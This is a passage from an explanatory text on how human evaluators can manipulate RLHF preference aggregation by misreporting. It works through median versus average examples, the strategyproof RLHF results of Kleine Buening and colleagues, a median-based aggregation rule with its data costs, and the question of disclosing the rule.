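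Medians are sometimes harder to manipulate than averages. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which one evaluator thinks an output deserves a 3 and two others give it a 6. By reporting 0, the first evaluator can pull the average down from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. This protection holds if the evaluator only wants the final rating to be close to their own, but it can fail if they care which output wins. Suppose Ann rates output s1 at 6 and output s2 at 5, while the other two evaluators rate s1 at 4 and 8, and s2 at 7 and 8. The medians are 6 for s1 and 7 for s2, so s2 wins. If Ann raises her rating of s1 to 10, its median becomes 8 and s1 wins.

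#### The price of honesty

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study reinforcers who misreport in order to influence the trained model. They show that existing methods, including MaxMin-RLHF, are not strategyproof. Their example for a method that maximises total value has two reinforcers and two outputs. We can call the features detail and warmth:

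| | Detail | Warmth | Value to Ann, who cares only about detail | Value to Ben, who cares only about warmth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output a | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Output b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

If Ann and Ben are both honest, the method chooses output a, which has a total value of 1, compared with 0.75 for b. But if Ann pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, her apparent value for a falls to zero. Output b then wins by 0.75 to 0.50, so Ann gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.50. In the worst case, a single strategic reinforcer can destroy almost all the value the method could have produced.

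Preventing this completely can also make the model much worse. Using the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k reinforcers, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best possible model. Suppose each of 100 people has a different favourite output, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and another output is worth 0.99 to everyone. Always following one person is strategyproof, but it produces an average value of 0.01 instead of 0.99, and so does picking that person at random.

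#### A median rule

Their own method relaxes the requirement, so that lying can bring only a small gain. It assumes that each person's values follow a linear reward, with a fixed weight for each feature. The developer then takes these steps:

1. Estimate each reinforcer's weights from that person's comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature across all the reinforcers, allowing for the margins of error.
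3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

The possible gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes, so it halves if everyone makes four times as many. This result holds only if the developer can vary each feature independently, for example by making answers warmer without making them longer. That would often be hard with a language model.

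The method also needs a lot of data. The bound on lost value includes a term proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of reinforcers and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. If the number of reinforcers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep this term constant, or eight times as many in total. With n fixed, this part of the guarantee gets weaker as reinforcers are added, even if they all agree.

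Another part of the bound shrinks as more people take part, but only if the median weight approaches the average. If 60% of people don't care about warmth and 40% care about it a lot, the median weight is zero however many people take part. The rule then limits exaggeration by giving no weight to the minority's strong preferences.

#### Disclosure and manipulation

Keeping the rule secret would make manipulation harder, which is an argument against Mishra's disclosure proposal. Conitzer and colleagues note that voters have less incentive to manipulate when they don't know the rule or how others will vote. But they doubt that developers can rely on this ignorance, and compare it to relying on obscurity for computer security. A developer could instead publish the rule and keep individual judgments private until training ends. In the Borda example, Ann needed to know both the rule and how Ben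 and Cara would vote.
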